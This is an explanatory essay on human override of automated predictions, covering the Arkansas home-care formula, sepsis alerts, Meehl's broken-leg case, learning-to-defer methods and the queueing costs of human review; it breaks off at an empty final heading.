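# Human override of automated predictions and its cost in scale and speed

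## What an override is and why it competes with scale

Human override means letting a person replace, change or stop what an automated system recommends or does. It matters wherever software acts on a prediction about something nobody has yet observed, such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient has a dangerous infection, or an aircraft is about to lose lift. A person with authority over such a system can catch errors that its designers never thought of. But that person has to review cases, which takes time that the automation is supposed to save.

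*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book on fairness in machine learning, gives an example from home care for disabled people. A computer formula set each person's hours of help using an assessment that included a field for foot problems. An assessor visited an amputee and recorded that the person had none. This was literally true, and anyone in the room could have seen that it was misleading, but the formula could use only what the assessor had entered.

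Their source is Lecher (2018), *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a report for The Verge on the US state of Arkansas. The amputee appears there on a list of "algorithmic absurdities" kept by Kevin De Liban, the legal-aid lawyer who sued the state for the claimants. The story therefore rests on one side's account, and Lecher does not report how many hours were lost because of the entry. It illustrates the mechanism better than it shows how often the mechanism does harm.

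An institution that automates a decision must choose all the criteria in advance. After that, as Barocas and colleagues point out, people can offer only evidence that the software has a field for. In Arkansas, assessors worked through a long questionnaire, but the formula used only about 60 of its items. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that in 2016 the state took away its nurses' discretion over hours of care and introduced the formula. Before then, a nurse could have given weight to the missing foot even though no one had planned for it.

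Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* that officials and algorithms differ in when their criteria can change. An official can rethink the criteria for a novel case before deciding it, but an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and at best someone corrects that boundary after the decision, once feedback arrives. The paper's example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed pictures of breastfeeding, and its moderators then had to work out whether a picture still qualified if the baby was not eating. The moderators could discuss the rule's purpose before deciding, whereas a trained classifier keeps or removes a picture based on past data.

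This argument is about when reconsideration can happen, and it doesn't establish that the person reconsiders well. Officials with discretion can also be biased or erratic. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the balance between rules and discretion as an ongoing dispute with no objective solution. Psychologists use the term "broken leg" for a rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out, and the next section explains their theory of when people should act on one.

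### One term for credit scores, sepsis alerts and stall protection

An automated predictor uses data to infer an unknown state or future outcome, then recommends or triggers an action. A credit score predicts repayment from a borrower's history, and a lender uses it to decide whether to grant the loan. A sepsis alert uses a patient's health record to warn that the patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompts a nurse or doctor to check. A flight-control protection detects from sensor readings that the wing is close to a stall and pushes the nose down without waiting for the pilot.

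Each of these systems acts on something it infers rather than observes, so the software can run exactly as written and the inference can still be false. In each case, a person with another source of information may know better. That person has perhaps days to intervene for the loan, minutes or hours for the patient, and seconds for the aircraft.

The term also applies regardless of how the rule was made. Barocas and colleagues distinguish software that applies rules people wrote by hand, software that imitates past human judgements, and software that learns from outcome data which criteria predict a target. The problem of the missing field arises even with handwritten rules. Arkansas's formula sorted people with something like a flowchart, but it was still a predictor because it used answers on a form to infer how much care a person needed.

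### Foreseen and unforeseen failures

Designers expect some causes of error, such as sensor dropouts and missing laboratory values, and can write a rule or an alarm for each. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed and tested on records of 515,720 patients. The model goes further by checking whether a case looks unfamiliar, for instance because of erroneous or missing data. If it does, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of issuing a prediction. Such a label can trigger deferral, a rule by which the system itself passes selected cases to a human.

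An unforeseen failure is an error whose cause the designers did not anticipate, so they built no rule or warning for it. A detector of unfamiliar cases helps only if the case looks unusual in the data it receives. The amputee's form would probably have passed such a check, because "no foot problems" is an ordinary answer. In a cockpit, an unforeseen failure may appear to the crew as an automation surprise, an automated action that the operator did not expect or cannot explain.

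The boundary between the two kinds moves as designers change the software. Once someone has noticed the amputee, a designer can add a field for amputation, and the next such case needs no human insight. The argument for giving a person override authority is therefore strongest for the first few cases of a new problem, before anyone has diagnosed and fixed the fault.

Distribution shift is a change that makes the cases a predictor receives differ from those it was built on, and it can bring whole classes of new cases at once. In early 2020 many American hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of health-record software. Covid-19 then brought in many patients with fevers caused by a viral infection, so fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as reliably as before. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week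 before each health system's first Covid case with the third week after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, yet alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the number of false alerts is uncertain. They did show that the burden on staff grew sharply, which increased the risk of alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to warnings because most of them are irrelevant.

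### Forms of override

A person can step in at several points in a decision. The earliest is before any action is taken, when someone must approve the proposed decision. A reviewer can also adjust the output, for example by granting 40 hours of care where the formula gives 32. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists changing the inputs as another option, alongside overwriting the decision. An assessor who had recorded a severe foot problem for the amputee would have overridden the Arkansas formula this way, without directly changing its result.

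When a system acts continuously, as in flight, a person has to take over while it is running. A person can also stop the system entirely. After a decision has taken effect, the person affected can appeal and a reviewer can reverse it, but by then that person may, for example, have lived for months on reduced care.

These forms of override differ in the mental effort they require. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) separates real-time control, as in automated driving, from discrete decisions about cases, as in warehouse purchasing, and ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort. The ranking depends mainly on how much planning an intervention needs. Hands-on correction ranks near the bottom because people can do it by practised routine. The top level includes holding back one order until a court has settled a precedent,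 when other deliveries depend on that order.

Overrides also differ in how many cases they affect. A case-level override changes a single decision, such as one loan or one alert. A system-level override changes or stops the predictor for many cases at once, for example by moving a threshold or switching it off. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital had reported too many sepsis alerts, and in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid patient, the hospital paused them all. This system-level override replaced thousands of individual dismissals, but it also stopped any correct alerts the model would have produced.

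Stopping a predictor causes little disruption only where something can replace it. On 14 May 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the state from using its care formula until it had adopted the rule with proper public notice. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public insurance programme that paid for the care, told the state that it would not approve the obvious alternative, which was to rely on the nurses' professional discretion. Four weeks after the ruling, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 870 applications were unprocessed and 1,360 people were due for an annual reassessment, in a programme that served 8,800.

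### Authority on paper and the means to use it

An institution can grant its staff the right to override predictions, but they can't exercise it without time, information and the standing to disagree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk reliably. The overseer needs causal power, which means being able to take an action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, which means knowing that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it. The overseer also needs self-control, which a tired or drunk person lacks, and fitting intentions, which means the will to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical factors: how often interventions are needed, how much time and effort each takes, and the consequences of delay.

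Appeals over home care in two American states went wrong in several of these ways. In Idaho, which had built its own formula, a lawyer for the claimants told Lecher that appeals were "really meaningless" because the people who handled them felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. In Arkansas, De Liban said, nurses told clients "It's not me; it's the computer". At one point, 196 people there had appealed and nine had won, most of them legal-aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. Nobody knows how many of the 196 decisions were wrong, so we can't tell how many errors the appeals missed. The record is still poor for a system that was later found to have made wrong calculations for hundreds of people because of a coding mistake about cerebral palsy.

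Another fault came to light in court when De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor whose organisation had designed the assessment, whether he could work out a claimant's category from her assessment report. Fries went through the numbers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes. Fries disputes that this version was an error, although he estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. Checking one case exposed a fault that affected the whole system, but it took a lawsuit and Fries's expertise to get that case checked.

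### What case-by-case review takes from scale

Scale means how many decisions a system makes per unit of staff time, and how fast it makes them. Once the software exists, processing another thousand loan applications adds almost nothing to the wage bill. But if someone must read each application, the number of decisions again depends on the number of readers. Barocas and colleagues observe that institutions could often add procedural protections to automated systems but are reluctant to because the protections reduce the savings.

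The second attraction of automated prediction is speed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites sepsis models with reported lead times of 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognise the condition. Every hour that a prediction waits for a reviewer shortens that lead by an hour. In aircraft stall protection, the time available to act may be shorter than the time a person needs to understand the situation, so a person cannot approve the system's action in advance and can only take over.

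The third is consistency, since software applies one rule to everybody. People in the same situation can expect the same answer and plan around it. Arkansas defended its formula this way, saying that the old assessments invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of such bias. With case-by-case review, decisions again vary between reviewers, and the same reviewer may decide differently at different times of day.

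Of the three, consistency is the least worth protecting. A rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong, as happened with the cerebral palsy mistake. Software that applies the same rules to everyone may also treat people inconsistently, because people still supply the data. De Liban found widely different scores for the same person when their condition had not changed, though Fries says studies show this is rare.

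Volume and speed are harder to dismiss, but how much work review takes depends on its design. A standard defence of coarse rules is that an institution may ignore relevant facts when finding them takes more effort than they are worth. Barocas and colleagues answer that the applicant often knows the missing fact and would gladly supply it with little effort. Reviewing only the decisions that people object to takes far fewer hours than reviewing every file. But it reaches only people who realise that something has gone wrong, and the claimants with cerebral palsy had no way to see a mistake in the code.

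Whether review is worthwhile depends on which outputs people override. The catch rate is the share of the predictor's errors that people override. The false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that they override. The override rate is the share of all outputs that they override. Suppose a predictor issues 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 30 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. The catch rate is 60%, the false-override rate is about 3%, and the override rate is 6%. The override rate alone doesn't measure the quality of review, because a reviewer who overrode 60 correct outputs and missed every error would also have a rate of 6%.

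Two obstacles recur in the evidence. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it or to miss what it fails to flag. This bias lowers the catch rate even where reviewers have full authority. The second is that the rates can be hard to compute because outcomes are known only for some decisions, a problem statisticians call selective labels. For example, a lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

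## When an override should improve on the prediction, in theory

### The broken-leg case

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and concluded that the formulas were seldom worse and often much better. But in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives him a 90% chance of going this Friday. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should put the chance near zero.

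Meehl returned to the broken-leg case in a 1957 article, *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare. If nobody in the sample used to build the formula had one, its effect can't be estimated from that sample. Adding a field for every such event wouldn't work, since the list of things that can keep a person at home is endless. But someone who hears about the leg doesn't need data on injured professors, because they already know that a broken leg stops people from getting about and that going to the cinema requires getting about.

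In Meehl's account, four features make this override safe. A broken leg is an objective fact that a doctor can establish with near certainty. We know from a vast amount of experience that it nearly always immobilises people. Its effect hardly depends on anything else about the person, so keen filmgoers stay at home as surely as reluctant ones. Finally, predicting from this fact requires no doubtful theory.

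Meehl contrasted the professor with a veteran called Jones, whose clinician wants to override the formula because of an interpretation of Jones's personality. This clinician may feel as sure as the professor's doctor but has far less reason to, because none of the four features holds for Jones. Another clinician may interpret his personality differently, and personality traits are only loosely linked to what people later do. The same trait may also lead two patients to act in opposite ways, depending on their circumstances, and the inference rests on a theory that other psychologists dispute.

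The Arkansas amputee's case resembles the professor's, since the missing foot was in plain view and bore directly on daily care. A loan officer who finds an applicant trustworthy is more like Jones's clinician. Many real overrides fall somewhere between, and for those Meehl proposed a test. Clinicians would record each case in which they thought the formula was wrong, and how confident they were, before anyone learned the outcome. Someone would then check how often they had been right. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes Meehl's verdict on a clinician who still does worse than the formula: "we would be well advised to ignore him." Experimenters have since run versions of this test by showing judges a formula's answer and letting them change it.

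Recht also explains why the formula starts with an advantage. Suppose every forecaster has the same record for each person, and we score them on their average success over many people. The best prediction for any record then depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people who share it. If 90% of them go to the cinema, a forecaster who wants the most correct answers should predict "goes" for all of them, because picking exceptions without further information lowers the score.

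The evidence fits this reasoning. Recht reports a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 predictions, in which mechanical methods were clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. But Meehl asked how clinicians and formulas compare when they have the same data, and news of a broken leg is extra data. The record of formulas is therefore strong evidence against overrides by a reviewer who rereads the same file, but much weaker evidence about overrides by one who knows something the file leaves out.

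### The condition for a net gain

Meehl's test can be written as a short formula. Let e be the predictor's error rate, h the catch rate and f the false-override rate. Assume that each output is a yes or a no, so that reversing a wrong one makes it right. People then correct a share eh of all cases and spoil a share (1 − e)f. Accuracy changes by

eh − (1 − e)f,

which is positive only if

e/(1 − e) > f/h.

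The left side is the odds that an output is wrong. The right side is the rate at which people override correct outputs divided by the rate at which they override wrong ones. The inequality holds exactly when more than half of all overrides are right. Meehl wanted to find out whether this was true of the clinician's exceptions. Where outputs are amounts, such as hours of care, a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another, so h should count only the overrides that arrive at a better amount.

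In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied the same reasoning to psychological tests. They argued that a test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than people could make by knowing only how common each condition is (the base rates). A test for a rare condition can fail that standard even when it distinguishes well between people with and without the condition. In an override, the predictor's error corresponds to the rare condition and the reviewer's suspicion corresponds to the test.

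Suppose reviewers check 10,000 cases, catching 60% of a predictor's errors and wrongly overriding 5% of its correct outputs. The predictor normally errs in 5% of cases, but a distribution shift raises that to 30%.

| | Normal conditions (e = 5%) | After a shift (e = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's errors | 500 | 3,000 |
| Errors people fix | 300 | 1,800 |
| Errors people create | 475 | 350 |
| Accuracy without overrides | 95% | 70% |
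| Accuracy with overrides | 93.25% | 84.5% |

These reviewers are twelve times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. They still do harm in normal conditions, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so the reviewers override more correct outputs than wrong ones. At their level of skill, overriding starts to help once the predictor's error rate passes one in thirteen, or about 7.7%.

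Overrides lower accuracy by 1.75 percentage points in normal conditions and raise it by 14.5 points during a shift. Always allowing them therefore improves overall accuracy only if shifts take up more than about 10.8% of the time, assuming a steady flow of cases. An institution that could tell when a shift had begun could allow overrides only during shifts and avoid the loss in normal conditions, but shifts are hard to detect when outcomes arrive late, as with loans that take a year to go bad.

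Costs change the result considerably. Let A be the cost of a predictor's error that nobody corrects, and B the cost of wrongly overriding a correct output. Overrides then pay when

e/(1 − e) > (f/h) × (B/A).

If an uncorrected error does twice as much harm as a wrong override, the break-even error rate falls from 7.7% to 4%. Overriding is then worthwhile even in normal conditions, although it still lowers accuracy. If a wrong override does five times as much harm as an uncorrected error, the break-even rate rises to about 29%. Overriding then gains almost nothing even under the shift in the table, because the 1,800 fixes barely outweigh 350 new errors that count five times each.

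Even with the same predictor, some overrides can need stronger grounds than others. A nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert may leave a dangerous infection untreated, while one who follows a false alert mostly loses some time, so dismissing an alert needs strong grounds. When the software has raised no alert but the nurse suspects sepsis, a weaker suspicion justifies a check, because an unnecessary check mostly loses time, while skipping a needed one may leave the infection untreated. If a hospital reports one override rate for both actions, readers can't tell how many overrides were of each kind.

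### Reviewers may change when the predictor does

The break-even figure of 10.8% assumes that h and f stay the same when a shift arrives, which is a weak assumption. Some shifts could raise the catch rate by making the predictor's errors obvious. A broken leg, for example, is easy to notice. But reviewers also learned from past cases, and Recht points out that neither the clinician nor the statistician can predict well when outcomes no longer resemble past experience. In early 2020, neither the doctors' experience nor the sepsis software's training data included Covid-19.

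Reviewers may also overreact to several bad outputs and start to distrust good ones, which raises the false-override rate, f. Suppose the shift in the table cuts the catch rate to 30% and raises f to 15%. Reviewers then fix 900 errors and create 1,050, so accuracy falls from 70% to 68.5%. Overriding does harm even though the predictor now makes six times as many errors as before. An institution that wants overrides to protect against shifts therefore needs evidence of how its reviewers perform during one, which a trial in normal conditions can't provide.

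Human reliability also varies from hour to hour, so a single value of h is an average over good and bad hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that people's performance changes systematically with fatigue and cognitive biases, in fields including radiology, aviation and the courts.

### Errors that more data will not remove

An institution can also respond to a high error rate by improving the predictor. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses mathematically when human limits on an algorithm remain useful as the algorithm gets more data. In its example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station's manager knows that the competitor around the corner charges $4.80 and refuses to go above $5.00. The final price is the lower of the software's figure and the manager's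 cap.

The cap changes the price only when it is below the software's recommendation, so a cap set too high has no effect. When the cap does apply, its value depends on whether it or the software's price is closer to the best price. This is the override condition applied to amounts. A cap set too low lowers recommendations that were already good.

Chen and colleagues then show that more data reduce and eventually eliminate the benefit of human input. In one example, software forecasts demand by averaging past observations, which scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 100 units. With 50 observations, their formula guarantees that a cap helps if its typical error when it is too low is at most 10 units. With 5,000 observations, the guarantee requires a typical error of at most 1 unit. The software improves with more data but the manager's rule of thumb does not, so the cap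 eventually does more harm than good.

This result depends on the algorithm approaching the right answer as it receives more data, and Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which it doesn't. The algorithm may lack relevant information, such as competitors' prices. Its designers may have assumed the wrong kind of relationship, for instance that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Or the data may contain recording errors.

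More data may not correct such an error, as the case of the missing competitor shows. Suppose two stations' prices have always moved together and the software has data on only one of them. It underestimates how many customers that station would lose by raising its price alone, because the rival's price also rose each time in the past. As the software gets more data, its recommendation gets closer to the price the two stations would set if they colluded, which is too high for one acting alone. Overriding the recommendation to match the competitor's price whenever the software's is higher improves revenue, provided the competitor's price isn't too low.

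These proofs are about simplified markets and don't show whether real managers set sensible caps. They do suggest that as a predictor improves, a reviewer's second estimate from the same data becomes less useful, but a reviewer who knows something missing from that data, such as the station around the corner, remains useful.

### Deferral: sending people the cases most likely to be wrong

In the 10,000-case example, reviewers lower accuracy in normal conditions because they see so many correct outputs and wrongly change some of them. Deferring only some cases to reviewers can raise accuracy if the selected cases have a high enough error rate. Suppose a rule selects 1,000 cases that include 300 of the 500 errors. The error rate in that group is 30%, so the same reviewers fix 180 errors and create 35. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96.45%, whereas reviewing every case would have lowered it to 93.25%,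 and people examine only a tenth of the cases.

The classic rule comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best way for a system to trade errors against rejected cases, which are cases it declines to decide. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and handing a case to a person has a loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should hand the case over whenever 1 − p is greater than c. With c at 0.2, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if that probability is below 0.2, and hands over everything in between.

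Chow's rule uses one price for every handover, as if people were equally good at every case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated the choice instead as one of allocating limited human effort. They worked with photographs of the back of the eye, from which doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. Their system divided the work as follows:

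1. A neural network graded each photograph and decided whether the patient needed a specialist.
2. A smaller network predicted how likely doctors were to get that photograph wrong, using disagreement between doctors as a stand-in for error.
3. Another small network predicted how likely the grading network was to get it wrong.
4. The difference between the two predictions gave each photograph a triage score.
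5. The photographs on which the algorithm had the greatest advantage went to the algorithm alone, and the doctors' gradings were shared out among the rest, so that each of those got more attention.

Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of photographs, and the algorithm alone on about 4%. Dividing the work between them in the best way reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5% of the photographs, and sharing the work also let several doctors look at a difficult image.

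The gain may be smaller in practice. Raghu and colleagues looked for the best division by testing several on photographs that already had agreed diagnoses, whereas a clinic would have to choose its division in advance. The doctors in the main analysis also graded without seeing the algorithm's answer. The study therefore shows the value of giving each case to whoever is better at it, but not whether doctors would correct an output they could see.

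Raghu and colleagues also considered a hospital that regards an algorithm's error as far worse than a doctor's. Such a hospital could still automate some cases, because the algorithm made no errors on the top 44% of photographs when they were ranked by the triage score. Ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which required no extra networks, reduced the error-free group to 35%. These figures come from one collection of photographs, and the algorithm might make errors in the same group with a new camera or a different population of patients.

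### Learning to defer

In Raghu's system, the grading network was fixed before anyone decided how to share the work. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues proposed taking the human into account when training both the predictor and the handover rule, an approach they called learning to defer. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 for each of two patients. Doctors are right 95% of the time about patients like the first, and 60% of the time about patients like the second. Chow's rule treats the two patients alike because the model is equally confident about both. A system that has learned to defer hands the first patient to a doctor and decides the second itself.

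To learn this, the system needs past cases with both the true answer and the person's decision. Training penalizes it for its own errors when it decides and for the person's errors when it defers. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a common form of the penalty for deferring, which adds a fixed amount for consulting the expert to a penalty if the expert is wrong. The fixed amount represents reviewers' time, but it doesn't account for what happens when more cases arrive than they can handle.

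In experiments with simulated decision-makers, *Predict Responsibly* found that learning to defer was more accurate than ordinary rejection at every rate of deferral. The best systems also outperformed the decision-maker alone and the model alone. These results probably overstate how well the method would work with real people, because simulated people have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a model can learn.

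Such a system is hard to train because the error count changes in jumps, so standard methods can't minimise it directly. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag gave different mistakes different weights and replaced the error count with a smooth substitute. They proved that the substitute is consistent, which means that minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also gives the best combined system of model and expert. The guarantee covers only the population that supplied the data, so it may not hold if that population shifts.

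Recent work relaxes the assumption that there is one expert with constant ability. A 2025 method, *Probabilistic learning to defer*, handles cases where the expert's decision is missing and controls how work is distributed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning while in use. One of its tests uses three artificial experts, two whose areas of knowledge gradually drift and one that guesses at random. Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule use the expert's recent performance, so that it can respond to a tired reviewer. They tested the method on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. These methods address part of the weak assumption about h and f by tracking changes in the human. This requires prompt feedback on whether the human was right, which a hospital may have within days but a lender may not have for years.

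### Errors made with confidence

Confidence-based deferral would not send the professor's case to a person, even though it is the clearest case for an override. The formula gives him a 0.90 chance of going to the cinema, and under Chow's rule with c at 0.2, the system accepts any prediction with a probability above 0.8 without human review.

Lowering c would catch this case, but it would also cause many more handovers and still miss a case where the formula gave .99. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability makes no difference to the decision once it is above the threshold. In the earlier example of deferral, 200 of the 500 errors remained among the 9,000 cases that nobody reviewed, so the catch rate for those errors is zero, however skilled the reviewers are. If a shift multiplies such errors without lowering the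 model's confidence, the number of deferred cases stays the same and reviewers get no sign that anything has changed.

One problem is that the estimated probabilities are often wrong. Raghu and colleagues had to recalibrate their network's output because deep neural networks are known to estimate their own reliability poorly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that using a separate threshold for each class of answer works better. Recalibration and separate thresholds help with errors that recur in past data, but they can't help with the professor, because .90 was an accurate probability for people with his record.

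Learning to defer doesn't rely on the model's confidence alone. If nurses have often corrected a formula's predictions for patients who have just had surgery, and the record shows the surgery, the system can learn to pass those patients to a nurse even when the formula's confidence is high. But it needs earlier examples to learn from, and an unforeseen failure has none the first time it happens.

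A common reply is that systems should also detect novelty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as applying where cases with similar data have different answers, and novelty rejection as applying where the system had little or no training data. A novelty detector could stop a model from giving a confident answer about a kind of patient that was not in its training data. Novelty detection can therefore address some failures, depending on where they show up.

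Some failures make the input itself look strange, and a detector can catch these, as the COMPOSER sepsis model does with its "indeterminate" label.

In other failures, each case looks ordinary but the data mean something different, as fever did once Covid-19 spread. A detector that checks one patient at a time may find nothing unusual. One that tracks the whole hospital could detect that fevers had become more common and prompt someone to pause or adjust the model, but it still couldn't identify which of the day's alerts were false.

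A novelty detector cannot identify which cases to defer when the decisive fact is missing from the data. If two professors have identical records but one has just broken his leg, the detector must defer both cases or neither, because it uses only the record. The same limit applies to the model's confidence, Raghu's triage score and any learned deferral rule that uses only the record. A more powerful model would not remove this limit, but adding a field for the missing fact would.

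A human reviewer in a distant office who receives only the record has the same limit as the detector. The assessor who visited the amputee could see what the form left out. An assessor who has seen this kind of information needs the authority to act on it, but doesn't need a deferral rule to override the prediction.

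## What human review costs in volume and time, in theory

A reviewer needs time to notice what a record leaves out. If an institution makes a million automated decisions a year and a reviewer can check each one in five minutes, checking them all takes 83,333 hours, or about 52 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year each. Checking 5% of them takes about 2.6 reviewers.

A reviewer can reread a file in five minutes, but noticing that someone is missing a foot might take a two-hour home visit. At two hours per case, checking everyone would require 1,250 reviewers, and checking 5% would require more than 60. The reviews most likely to reveal information the predictor lacks are therefore often the longest.

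An institution can also set the review hours first, which then limits how many cases people see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors are costly, caps total review time at, for example, 100 hours a week. That covers 1,200 five-minute cases a week, or about 6% of the million decisions a year. The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush. Submissions over the cap can take a second route, but a queue forms there too if they arrive faster than staff can process them.

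### How long a case waits

The 52 reviewers would have no spare time. Because cases arrive unevenly, some would have to wait, and the team could never clear the backlog. The simplest model of this is the single-server queue, in which one reviewer takes cases that arrive at random. If an average of λ cases arrive per hour, the reviewer can clear an average of μ per hour, and review times are exponentially distributed, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. At five minutes a case, μ is 12.

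| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.8 | 98% | 5 hours |

Increasing arrivals from 11 to 11.8 adds about 7% to the work and makes the delay five times as long. At 12 or more arrivals, the backlog grows without limit.

Delay also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the mean wait before a review starts is

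ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × the mean review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. Suppose 90% of cases take two minutes and the other 10% take 32. The average is still five minutes, but at 11 arrivals an hour the mean time to a decision doubles to about two hours, because every case behind a hard one has to wait for it.

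For the same reason, a tool that saves time on the average task can make the queue slower. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft it takes half an hour of checking, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the check misses and that causes extra work later, so the average task takes 0.85 hours. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The AI route becomes faster only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual team is close to its limit. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an institution should count the time spent on missed errors as well as on review.

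Cases wait much less when a larger team shares one queue, because each case goes to whoever is free first. A million decisions spread over 1,600 working hours arrive at 625 an hour. If 58 reviewers share the queue, they are busy 90% of the time and the mean wait is under a minute. An institution that checks every decision therefore needs about six more people than the simple calculation gives, but it can avoid long delays.

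The 5% check is more fragile. It brings in about 31 cases an hour, and with three reviewers, each case takes about 15 minutes, including the wait. If one reviewer is ill, the other two fall behind by about seven cases every hour. The same problem arises wherever only a few specialists are qualified to review a decision.

### Actions that cannot wait

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which presents a design for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, review fails as a safeguard, even if the reviewer eventually gives the right answer.

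Some reviews can come too late even when the average review is fast enough. In the single-server queue with 11 arrivals an hour, served in order, the mean time to a decision is one hour, but about 37% of cases take longer than that and 5% take more than three hours. If staff can reverse a payment for only an hour after it leaves, more than a third of the reviews come too late. Holding each payment until someone has reviewed it would prevent this, but it would make everyone wait.

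Neither approach works in flight. When a wing is close to a stall, there may be only seconds to act. Even a reviewer with no queue needs five minutes in this example, so adding reviewers would not help. Designers have to choose in advance what the automation may do, and the pilot needs a control that works immediately.

### What random sampling can find

If there is time, an institution can have reviewers check a random sample of decisions. This can catch errors that the predictor makes with high confidence, which confidence-based deferral never sends to a reviewer.

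If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n random reviews all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 0.1% of cases, that chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 reviews. An institution that samples 5% of a million decisions a year reviews about 137 a day, so it needs about 22 days to reach 3,000. By then it has made about 60,000 decisions, about 60 of them faulty.

| Share of cases with the fault | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 5% sampling | Decisions made by then | Faulty decisions by then |
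|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Under half a day | About 1,200 | About 60 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 22 days | About 60,000 | About 60 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 219 days | About 600,000 | About 60 |

The last column stays the same because, however rare the fault is, a 95% chance of seeing it requires reviewing enough cases to include about three faulty ones on average. At 5% sampling, three faulty cases in the sample correspond to 60 in total. A rarer fault takes longer to find but also affects people more slowly. To reduce the 60, the institution has to sample more. Sampling 10% of cases reduces it to 30, and sampling 50% reduces it to six.

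This assumes that reviewers recognise the fault. With the 60% catch rate and 5% false-override rate from the previous section's example, they need about 5,000 reviews for a 95% chance of catching the 0.1% fault, and about 100 people receive a faulty decision in the meantime. In those reviews, they would overrule about three faulty outputs and 250 correct ones, and someone would then have to notice that the three have a common cause. If the decisive fact is missing from the record, a reviewer who sees only the record may never recognise the fault, however large the sample.

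When sampling does work, it takes little staff time. The 3,000 reviews take 250 hours, and the resulting system-level override can stop the fault for everyone who comes later. It doesn't help the 60 people already affected, and the sample identifies only about three of them. If the fault is visible in the data, such as a diagnosis the software failed to use, staff can find the rest quickly with a search. Otherwise, they would have to reread 60,000 decisions, which takes 5,000 hours. Even the people they find may already have gone without care or credit for weeks.

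### Whether appeals cancel the savings

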